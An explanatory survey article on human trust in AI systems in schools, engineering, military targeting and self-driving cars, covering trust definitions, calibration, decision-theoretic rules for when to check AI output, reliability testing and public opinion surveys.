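# Trust in AI systems in education, engineering, military and autonomous settings

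## What trust in an AI system means, and who does the trusting

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when they are uncertain how it will perform and stand to lose something if it fails. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who worked on human control of machines, suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with one another. From the late 1980s, researchers tested this idea on people running simulated industrial plants. AI systems now comment on essays, check structural calculations, identify military targets and drive cars. People trust these systems to very different degrees, and what would justify that trust also varies.

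A company might sell the same general-purpose AI model, which can read text and images, to a school, an engineering office and an army unit. The school uses it to give feedback on homework, the engineering office to check the calculation for a steel beam, and the army unit to suggest targets from drone footage. The users in each place need to know quite different things before they rely on the model.

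The student needs to know whether the comments match what the teacher is looking for, and whether the model is good at this subject. A bad comment loses the student a mark or teaches them something wrong, but the teacher can usually correct it. The engineer needs to know whether the model has read the loads, units and supports correctly and applied the right edition of the building code, because the working will look just as fluent if it has not. She can redo the calculation by hand. The targeting officer needs to know how often the model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in this terrain, how old the footage is and who else is nearby. He may have only minutes and no second view of the scene, and he cannot undo a strike if he later learns it was a mistake.

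### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

One of the most cited definitions in the field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See changed the definition because, on their account, beliefs about a machine produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, so defining trust as an intention, such as willingness, confuses it with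 these other causes.

Distinguishing trust from reliance matters much more than choosing between "attitude" and "willingness" to define trust. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a student who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer because the essay is due in an hour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they trust a system but do not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. A questionnaire on trust therefore cannot substitute for a log of use, or vice versa.

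Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that would justify trust. Engineers can build reliability into a product, but Everett and colleagues point out that they cannot build in trust, because people base it on whatever cues they have. A beam checker with years of validated results may deserve trust but not get it because its interface is clumsy.

Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds what that performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Their examples of overtrust are pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust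 is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust can be about right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with capability. A teacher's trust has poor resolution if they feel the same mild confidence in a feedback tool that is right 60% of the time and in one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a person might trust a model on grammar but not on historical fact, or trust a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow. General-purpose models probably make specificity harder, because they use the same window and the same confident prose for tasks they do well and tasks they do badly.

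Two more terms describe particular decisions. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. The officer who approves a strike on a misidentified lorry shows the first form, and the driver who does not brake because the car sounded no warning shows the second. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct automated advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgement, as when an engineer discards a correct warning about buckling because a senior colleague thinks the beam looks fine. Visible mistakes encourage algorithm aversion because, according to Everett and colleagues, people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it err, especially on a task they consider easy.

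*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) uses "automation bias" to mean too much trust and "algorithm aversion" to mean too little. This shorthand is convenient, but automation bias can also occur when trust is well calibrated. Suppose a checker is right 99 times in 100 and an engineer trusts it exactly that much. In the hundredth case she will probably accept its error, which counts as automation bias. Whether she should have checked its answer anyway depends on how serious an error would be and how much effort a check takes.

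People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that scored people on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. The result surprised the field, and Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

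### Grounds for trust, in people and in software

Mayer and colleagues were writing about managers and employees. From a scattered literature, in which some authors named a single basis for trust and others as many as ten, they drew three:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive.
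- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

They use the example of a mentor to show why all three are needed. A mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague may report a mistake the colleague confided, because doing so helps the company. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works can damage the colleague's career while trying to help. Predictability does not make up for a missing quality, since employees keep bad news from a boss who always punishes the person who brings it.

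Ability applies to software fairly easily, and so does Mayer and colleagues' remark that trust is specific to a domain. They would trust a technical expert with an analysis but perhaps not with an important customer. Similarly, a tool's good feedback on essays is no evidence that it can analyze beams. Benevolence is a poorer fit, because the homework tool does not wish the student well and the company that sells it has the profit motive that the definition of benevolence excludes. Integrity is also a poor fit, because software does not hold principles that it could keep or betray. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition". Because the restriction concerns perception, a chatbot can meet it if the user believes, mistakenly or not, that it has intentions.

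Lee and See replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with three corresponding grounds for trusting automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is the system's reliability and its competence at the user's task, now and in the past. Process is how the system works, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the system was built, and whether the present use falls within what its designers intended. The match is loosest for purpose, which concerns whether the designers made the system for this job rather than whether the other party means well. Lee and See accept this difference, writing that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers.

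The new set of grounds for trust fits the beam checker well. Performance is its record on calculations with known answers, process is its method of analysis, and purpose is the range of structures its makers intended it for. The set fits a large general-purpose model less well. Few users can inspect the process, and Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether making a model's workings interpretable raises trust. The purpose is vague because the product is sold for almost everything. Users therefore rely mainly on performance, and Lee and See report from research on human relationships that trust based on one ground tends to be fragile.

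The grounds for trust can also develop in an unexpected order. Trust between people often begins with observed reliability and ends in something like faith. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what an automated controller was for began with faith and judged its predictability later. A vendor's description of an AI tutor could plausibly have the same effect on a school.

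Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, real trust responds to goodwill or a sense of obligation, and AI has neither. One reply is that people do treat AI as something to trust. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say the same of the moon. That finding is about psychology and does not refute the philosophers' argument. The argument is also useful in practice because it directs attention to the people behind the system, who have motives and obligations and can be asked for evidence.

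### Advice, action and teamwork

What a user has to judge also depends on what the system is allowed to do. The beam checker is a decision-support system, meaning software that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person, so the engineer can weigh each result before anything happens. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. If a person watches and can step in, the action is supervised, as in a car that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The driver then has to notice a failure in time, which is a different skill from assessing a recommendation. If nobody watches, as with a driverless taxi or grading software whose marks go straight onto the record, the action is unsupervised, and whoever deployed the system decided to rely on it, perhaps months earlier.

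These distinctions are not sharp. An officer with ten seconds to accept or refuse a suggested target is formally taking advice, but he has hardly more room for judgement than the driver.

Researchers call people and AI systems a human-AI team when they share a task and depend on each other's work. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) explains interdependence through the example of a blind person and a guide dog. The person needs the dog to navigate, but once the dog leads, the person also needs a way to control where it goes. Adding a capable machine to a task creates the same kind of dependencies, and designers have to provide for them.

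Johnson and colleagues say a machine partner should be observable, predictable and directable. Observable means that its partners can see its status, what it knows and what it is about to do, as when a car's display shows which vehicles the sensors have detected. Predictable means that partners can rely on its behaviour when planning their own, so a car should brake for the same obstacle in the same way each time. Directable means that a partner can change what it does, for example by taking the wheel or by telling a targeting system to exclude an area around a hospital.

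Warning signals matter when behavior becomes less predictable. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of drivers who switch on their emergency blinkers to warn others that they may no longer behave as expected. A language model that moves from a familiar problem to one it handles badly may give no such warning.

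The requirements can also conflict. A more adaptable machine may be less predictable, as Klein and colleagues noted long before vendors began updating models every few months. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) still find the research fragmented, with many studies of a single challenge such as trust calibration and too little attention to the adaptability that real teams need.

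### Who relies and who bears the harm

A system's stakeholders include anyone who uses, orders, approves or is affected by it, though so far "the user" has stood for all of them. The European Union's AI Act names providers, deployers and affected persons in a definition of AI literacy that Haritz and colleagues quote. A slightly finer division helps for the four settings. The table gives only typical arrangements, because law and contracts vary between countries.

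| Setting | Who chooses the system | Who uses it | Who answers for it | Who bears the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | School leaders or an education authority | Teachers and students | The teacher for the mark, the school for the tool | Students |
| Engineering firm | Management, sometimes the individual engineer | Engineers | The engineer who signs the design, and the firm | Occupants, builders and the client |
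| Military unit | A defence ministry or senior command | Operators and commanders | The commander and the state | Civilians, the unit's own side, anyone wrongly targeted |
| Car | The buyer or a fleet operator | The driver, or passengers if no one drives | The driver while supervising; otherwise often the maker or operator | Occupants, pedestrians and other road users |

The driver is the only user in the table who routinely risks physical injury from the system's mistakes, and pedestrians share that risk without having agreed to it. The definitions of trust above do not quite cover this, because in them the person willing to depend on the system is also the one vulnerable to its mistakes. The targeting officer is willing to depend on the model, but he personally risks his career, his conscience or the mission. A civilian near the target could be killed, and she never agreed to that risk.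 Her trust plays no part in the decision, though the system's trustworthiness matters more to her than to anyone.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a system differently when the risk falls on someone else. In studies that Everett and colleagues review, people trusted self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and trusted cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. In a simulated drone strike, participants with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions than participants without it. This was only a simulation, and people who feel less responsible do not necessarily take less care.

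An older experiment suggests the opposite. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of the decision to delegate when participants knew they were delegating to a machine. One explanation, reported by Lee and See, is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it with a machine. If both findings hold, it may matter whether users still see the system as equipment or have begun to treat it as a colleague who shares the blame.

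## Theory: why the same reliability can be enough in one setting and too little in another

A model that is right 99 times in 100 may be good enough to comment on homework but not to approve a beam calculation that nobody else checks. Decision theory can explain the difference. It compares options by their expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

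### When to accept an answer unchecked

Suppose a model gives an engineer an answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, and L the loss if she acts on it and it is wrong. If she accepts it unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − p)L. She can instead spend c, in time or money, on a check that catches an error with probability d. She corrects the errors she catches and misses the rest, so checking costs her c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L in all. Accepting the answer unchecked is cheaper only if

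p > 1 − c/(dL).

The fraction c/(dL) is the error rate she can tolerate without checking. If a check costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, on average, when an answer is wrong, she can skip it as long as fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. She should demand higher reliability before skipping a check that is cheaper or better at catching errors. An engineer who rarely spots errors gains little by checking, so there is reason to train her or give the check to someone else. The rule assumes that a check never rejects a right answer and that correcting an error costs nothing extra, so it makes checking look slightly better than it is.

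A targeting officer with ten seconds to decide has no time for a check, so he can only act or hold back. Suppose a strike is correct with probability p, a correct strike brings a benefit B, a wrong one brings a loss L, and holding back brings nothing. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p > L/(L + B).

The table applies both formulas to invented numbers in arbitrary units.

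| Case | Loss L | Check or benefit | Accept or act only if p is above | Decision when p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework exercise | 10 | c = 1, d = 0.9 | 0.889 | Accept: expected cost 0.1, against 1.01 with a check |
| Structural calculation | 10,000 | c = 10, d = 0.95 | 0.99895 | Check: expected cost 15, against 100 without |
| Target, no time to check | 1,000 | B = 5 | 0.995 | Hold back: acting loses 5.05 on average |

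In this example, the loss from a wrong strike is only a tenth of the loss from a structural failure, yet the officer is in a harder position because he cannot remove any of his risk. The engineer can remove most of hers with a check that adds a loss of 10 units. Skipping that check would make sense only if the model erred less than once in 950 answers.

The officer's threshold also depends on what he stands to gain. If the vehicle on his screen is about to fire on his unit, so that B is 100 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909, and the same 99% model is now good enough.

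Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived a rule similar to the checking rule. Their user either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem again herself. A correct decision scores 1, a mistake scores −β, and solving the problem herself deducts λ. If her own accuracy is a, she should accept when the model's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If she never errs, this is the rule above with a perfect check. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, she should then accept at 75% confidence or more. If she is right only 90% of the time, she should accept from 65%, because her own answer is less reliable.

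The value of p therefore describes an individual answer, not the system as a whole. A model's accuracy on answers that the user will redo anyway does not help her, so Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of the user and model together instead of accuracy. On hospital data about which patients die, this training lowered a simple linear model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But the payoff measured on the test cases fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This result does not refute the argument that accuracy matters only on answers the user will not redo, though the training method does not look ready for use.

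People can often accept an answer, check it or refuse to act on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on software agents that act on stored information, compares these three options when the check is fallible but cheap enough to be worth using. It proves that, at the same probability of error, acting is best when the stakes are low, checking when they are middling and abstaining when they are high. An answer that passes the check is still occasionally wrong, and if the possible loss is large enough, even that remaining risk is too great to accept. If the structural failure in the table cost 10 million instead of 10,000, the errors that the check misses would cost 5,000 on average, so a firm that could drop the design for 2,000 should do so.

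Checks also vary in thoroughness. An engineer might compare the model's figure with a rule of thumb before deciding whether to redo the whole calculation. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy for such a pair of checks has two thresholds. The engineer accepts the answer if it does very well on the quick check, rejects it if it does very badly, and redoes the calculation only if the result falls in between.

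### Whose loss, and what a student loses by being given the answer

L depends on whose loss is counted, and the person who decides whether to check is often not the person who suffers from an error. Suppose a wrong comment on an essay causes a loss of 10 for the student but only 2 for the teacher, who may have to deal with a complaint. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, a teacher who counts only her own loss will skip the check if the tool is right more than 44% of the time. The student would want her to check unless the tool is right more than 89% of the time.

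*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last and is harder to make. The worker weighs her own gains and losses, while her employer judges the outcome by its own. In the worked example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Because she has less at stake, she may check less than her employer would like, even if she is perfectly rational and well informed about the AI. Training to reduce automation bias would not make her check more, because she doesn't have that bias.

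Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes abruptly. In their model, a worker's best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, so two engineers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors can treat the same tool in opposite ways, one checking its work carefully and the other not at all. The model assumes that workers optimise, but real workers do so only roughly, so behaviour probably changes more gradually in practice.

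A civilian's loss enters the targeting officer's calculation only if law, orders or conscience put it there.

Schools have a further cost that has nothing to do with errors. A student who accepts a finished answer may not learn what the exercise was for. Call the value of that lost learning k, and assume that checking the answer properly restores it. Accepting now costs (1 − p)L + k, so the student should accept only if

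p > 1 − (c − k)/(dL).

For the exercise in the table, k = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.889 to 0.944. At k = 1, which equals the cost of the check, c, the threshold reaches 1. When k is greater than c, accepting even a perfect answer costs the student more than checking it, so the student should not simply accept it, however much the model improves.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking restores the learning. A student who reads a correct proof and agrees with it has not done what the student who wrote it did. If only unaided work restores the learning, the comparison should be with the effort of doing the exercise alone. Trials with students can measure how large k is in practice. The same term applies to a junior engineer who is supposed to be learning to do the calculation, but hardly at all to a senior one.

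### How anyone can know p

The rule is only as accurate as the estimate of p. If a system fails with probability F on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for F gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. For small F, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

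For the thresholds in the table, a school would need about 27 flawless exercises, an army about 600 flawless identifications and an engineering firm about 2,850 flawless calculations. A single error raises each number by more than half. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the vendor changes the model.

Proving reliability through road tests becomes impractical when the failures are rare disasters. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the American road death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths,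 which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars make the measurement harder, because there are fewer failures to count. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison. A regulator can therefore hope to get road-test evidence about injuries before release, but not about deaths.

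The robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The company still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal collision in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car then struck the rider. The robotaxi may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers, because their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths regardless of fault. Even one death in 271.3 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 1.75 per 100 million, which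 is above the human rate. Mileage alone therefore cannot yet show whether these cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in use. That is roughly true for a beam checker if the firm tests it on its own kind of work, because nobody designs a building to fool the software. But an enemy will try to fool a targeting system. Suppose a recogniser is right on 99.9% of test images, above the threshold of 99.5% in the table, and the enemy finds a decoy that deceives it half the time. Reliability falls below the threshold if the decoy appears in more than about 8 images per 1,000, and to about 95% if it appears in one image in ten. More peacetime testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test set did not include the decoy.

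Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, lists electronic warfare and poisoned training data among the causes of error in military AI. Wood also notes that a network can spread one failure across many weapons. A decoy that works on one drone then works on all of them at once, which increases both the loss and the chance of error.

Testers can and should play the enemy, but their results cover only the tricks they thought of. Decoys fool human gunners too, so the fair comparison is with a person facing the same deception. An officer still cannot simply use a peacetime score as the value of p. Schools have the same problem on a smaller scale when students learn which phrases an automated marker scores highly.

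### Whether trust is only a matter of these quantities

The discussion so far has treated schools, engineering firms, armies and cars as one problem with different numbers. *PA-User* (2026) takes this approach in a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, who accept, verify or discard each item. It represents the stakes in each domain with a single number taken from surveys: 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. If all these numbers are zero, the simulated readers accept everything.

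The philosophers who hold that people can rely on AI but not trust it say this is because AI has no goodwill. They would object that such a model leaves trust out. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Kant's neighbours could use his regular walk as a clock. If he overslept, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never agreed to keep time for them. If they had trusted his goodwill, he could have betrayed them. On this view, the engineer relies on the beam checker and trusts the colleague who countersigns her work, whatever their error rates. Onora O'Neill, in *A Question of Trust* (2002), cared less about increasing trust than about helping people trust the right people. She argued that they need information they can check for themselves, and doubted that more audits and targets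 would provide it.

A defender of the rule can reply that goodwill does not make a calculation correct. That seems right for the engineer, who can redo the work by hand. It is less convincing for a head teacher, who will probably never run a proper test and takes p from the vendor's brochure. If the vendor has hidden failures, she has relied on a bad number and the vendor has also betrayed her. Users who take the estimate from someone else therefore still need trust in Baier's sense, and this trust matters most where they cannot test the system themselves.

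Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, treat trust as a moral relationship. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, they argue that trust carries expectations about motives, character and responsibility, and that calling software trustworthy can hide the people who owe honesty and care to those it affects. They want developers to work with communities over long periods, and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the design. They also regard distrust as a legitimate response to past surveillance or discrimination, whereas a calibration study might record it as an error.

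The rule can account for part of this. If a marking tool is worse at judging second-language writers, p is lower for them and their distrust is well calibrated. A warm relationship with a community does not reduce a model's error rate, and someone still has to measure it. But the rule cannot determine who should set L, or whether a school may impose the tool on students who have no say. Those questions concern obligations between people, which a school could fail to meet even if it got every number right.

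Wood, writing in military ethics, suggests that soldiers should think of themselves as "handlers" of AI systems, like dog handlers. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but they trust the dog because they know it well. Explanations from an AI do not remove the need for trust, since the user has to trust the explanations too. Wood therefore wants handlers to help train the system, try to break it, decide in the field whether to use it, and help find out afterwards what went wrong. This familiarity would let them sense a problem quickly when there was no time for a proper check.

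Under the rule, instinct adds a check that takes almost no effort to the case that had none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a handler's instinct stops 60% of wrong identifications and, mistakenly, 10% of right ones. Of 1,000 identifications by the 99% model, he acts on 891 right ones and 4 wrong ones. With B = 5 and L = 1,000, he gains 4,455 and loses 4,000, so acting on the targets that feel right becomes worthwhile. If his instinct stops only half of the errors, he loses 5,000 and should hold back. The proposal therefore depends on the share of errors that instinct stops, which only experiments could measure. Those experiments may be slow to come, since Wang and colleagues found that the long-term growth of human-agent teams remained underexplored in the 133 studies they reviewed.

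Wood concedes that a dog errs through fear or frenzy in a particular situation, while an AI's mistake may be a sign of a larger fault. Handlers can also become too attached, and he cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Retraining could also change the system's behaviour overnight and make the handler's familiarity with it out of date.

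He also separates performance trust, which concerns reliability and capability, from moral trust, which concerns sincerity and ethics. Peacekeepers may distrust a lethal drone that a regular unit trusts, because their missions differ. The rule easily accounts for this through B and L. It can also count civilian deaths in L, so that a system which strikes less often but spares more people rates higher. The rule handles prohibitions less well. As Wood notes, a weapon whose effects soldiers cannot control is impermissible under humanitarian law, and no value of B makes it permissible. The military setting therefore differs from homework in more than its numbers, because the rule applies only to weapons the law permits.

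*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the whole approach. Its hypothetical example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was right and the hiker's trust was justified, but that does not show the decision was good. Deciding whether to trust the AI was only one way to deal with the uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

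Benk and Sokol base their explanation on the difference between small worlds, where the possible states and consequences are known, and large worlds, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Calibrated trust needs a standard of correctness, a stable point of comparison and a fixed list of options. Large-world decisions may lack all three, and if an AI changes what its user wants during a conversation, it also changes the standard of correctness. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility in large worlds.

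*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make appropriate reliance more exact. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It then compares people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task and measures two losses separately, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has defined the decision problem.

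They accept that calibration suits well-defined problems, and much of what AI does in the four settings is well defined. A beam either meets the code or doesn't, and a lorry is either military or civilian, even if nobody can tell which in time. Essay quality is less clear, since two good teachers may disagree about the mark, and p then has no single value. Wider decisions, such as whether to strike at all or what a course should teach, are even less well defined. The rule is therefore useful for narrow questions, as long as nobody treats a 99.9% reliable identification of a target as an equally reliable case for attacking it.

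Someone still has to make the wider decisions, and rough numbers can help. If an officer can say only that p is between 0.95 and 0.999, and the lower end is below his threshold, he has a reason to hold back. Such a range would not have helped the hiker, who never thought to ask about shelter.

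## Surveys: who says they trust AI, for what use and in whose hands

People deciding whether to rely on an AI system seldom know how often it is right. They judge it by its reputation, their opinion of the school, army or company that uses it, and how comfortable they feel with the idea. Researchers have surveyed people about these judgements for more than a decade, and the answers depend heavily on what the AI would do and who would run it.

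### Differences between uses

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. Biały and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Crossref, ranked more than 1,000 results by relevance, and added further works from the reference lists of the most relevant. Nearly 60% of the studies used surveys, and 28% covered the United States. Security was the subject of 29 studies, education of 17 and autonomous vehicles of 10. Engineering had no separate category, perhaps because few members of the public have a view on who should check engineering work. The review describes patterns without pooling the results statistically, so it cannot show how much more people trust AI in one sector than in another.

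The influences on people's survey answers can be sorted into three groups. Individual factors include age, gender, education and experience with the technology. Men, younger people and people with more schooling usually view AI more favourably. Contextual factors include the country, the institution that runs the system and the purpose it serves. Technical factors include reliability, transparency and whether a person stays in control. One answer can reflect all three. For example, somebody who objects to face recognition at a protest may dislike the police, the purpose or the error rate.

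In education, teachers and students are fairly open to AI that supports teaching and much less open to AI that replaces it. In security, support depends heavily on the purpose. Boudreaux and colleagues found in 2024 that more than 80% of Americans supported software that assesses risk in emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45% supported using it to judge whether someone might commit a violent crime, and 36% supported using it to judge whether someone might break immigration law.

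Military AI is the most controversial use in Biały and colleagues' review. In a 2015 American experiment, 41% of respondents supported autonomous weapons when the researchers described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61% when the researchers described them as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. British focus groups in 2022 accepted AI for military logistics but not for decisions to kill. Japanese respondents in 2024 had no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones, so the wish to keep a human in control may not be universal.

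The main worries about autonomous vehicles are reliability and giving up control. Using surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries, Tennant found in 2021 that about half of respondents felt uncomfortable about riding in an autonomous vehicle or driving alongside one, while about 30% felt comfortable.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports newer figures from the International Social Survey Programme. About 42,000 adults in 29 countries rated how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, from 0 to 10. On average across the countries, 57% chose 0 to 3, which Bautista and colleagues count as uncomfortable. About half were uncomfortable with the idea of a robot operating on them. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average with both, and people in the Philippines were the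 least comfortable.

Such rankings make nationality look more important than it is, because only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. The share of people who worry that AI will take over many jobs ranges from about 43% in Finland to about 82% in the Philippines, but both countries have many people who worry and many who don't. Some institutes also asked their questions in late 2022 and others in early 2026, so part of the difference between two countries may come from when people were asked.

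*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) compared people's willingness to accept AI in four roles, using responses from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries in July and August 2023. About 76% would accept an AI companion, 61% would discuss a mental health problem with AI, 50% would let AI teach their child and 45% would let it diagnose them. Acceptance of an AI teacher ranged from 25% to 77% across countries.

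The wording of the questions probably explains some of this order. The companion would help with "day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, and the mental health problem was a "minor" one. The questions about the teacher and the doctor mentioned no human supervising the AI. The teacher question also differs from the rest because the respondent's child would bear the risk.

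People who accepted AI in one role tended to accept it in the others, so their answers about AI teachers partly reflect their views of technology in general. The best predictor of acceptance was how much people trusted information they saw online. Of those with fairly low trust in it, 38% would let AI teach their child, compared with 62% of those with fairly high trust. However, the paper describes the trust scale inconsistently, labelling 5 as complete trust but then stating that higher scores mean less trust, so this result holds only if the analysts coded the answers the right way round.

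### Trust in whoever runs the system

Trust transfer occurs when people extend their trust in one party to another they associate with it. A patient who trusts a hospital may trust its diagnostic software without knowing anything about it. Biały and colleagues cite evidence of this from several countries. In Thailand, trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government. British interviewees discussing AI in maternity care trusted universities and the National Health Service more than private companies to develop it.

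Most of this evidence is correlational, and some people may be more trusting than others in general, which would produce the same pattern without any transfer of trust. Kleizen and colleagues gave people in a Belgian experiment general information about the ethics of government AI projects, and it had little effect on trust. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government and in AI were better predictors, so a school or ministry probably cannot earn trust in a system by publishing a statement of principles.

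Whether people are right to trust an AI system because they trust the institution using it depends on what the institution has done to test the system. A good hospital may use software that has been through trials. Even a good school may have no staff who could run a trial, so parents who trust an AI tutor because they trust the school may be relying only on the vendor's marketing.

In February 2024, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,132 American adults how much they trusted each of ten institutions to use AI responsibly. The military and health care organisations tied for first in Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse 2024* (2024), with 55% each, followed by higher education with 52%.

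The military does less well in newer data, although the question has changed. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how much they trusted institutions to responsibly use technology, not AI in particular (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). Of these, 74% trusted health care providers, 66% schools, 58% the military and 47% technology companies. Opinion was more divided on the military than on schools, with more people trusting it a great deal (25% against 20%) and more not trusting it at all (15% against 9%).

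*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026 that asked about AI itself but left out the military. Net trust, the share who said an institution could be trusted with AI minus the share who said it could not, was −1 for health care providers, −3 for schools and universities, −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. Employed adults in the 2024 poll gave higher education +20. Some of the fall may come from the change of wording, since "schools and universities" covers more than higher education, but answers to other questions also suggest that Americans have become warier.

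People can trust an institution without supporting everything it might do with AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, soon after YouGov's. In it, 36% supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it, while 45% supported using AI for military surveillance and 44% opposed it. Evidently some people trust the military with technology in general but not with AI that selects targets.

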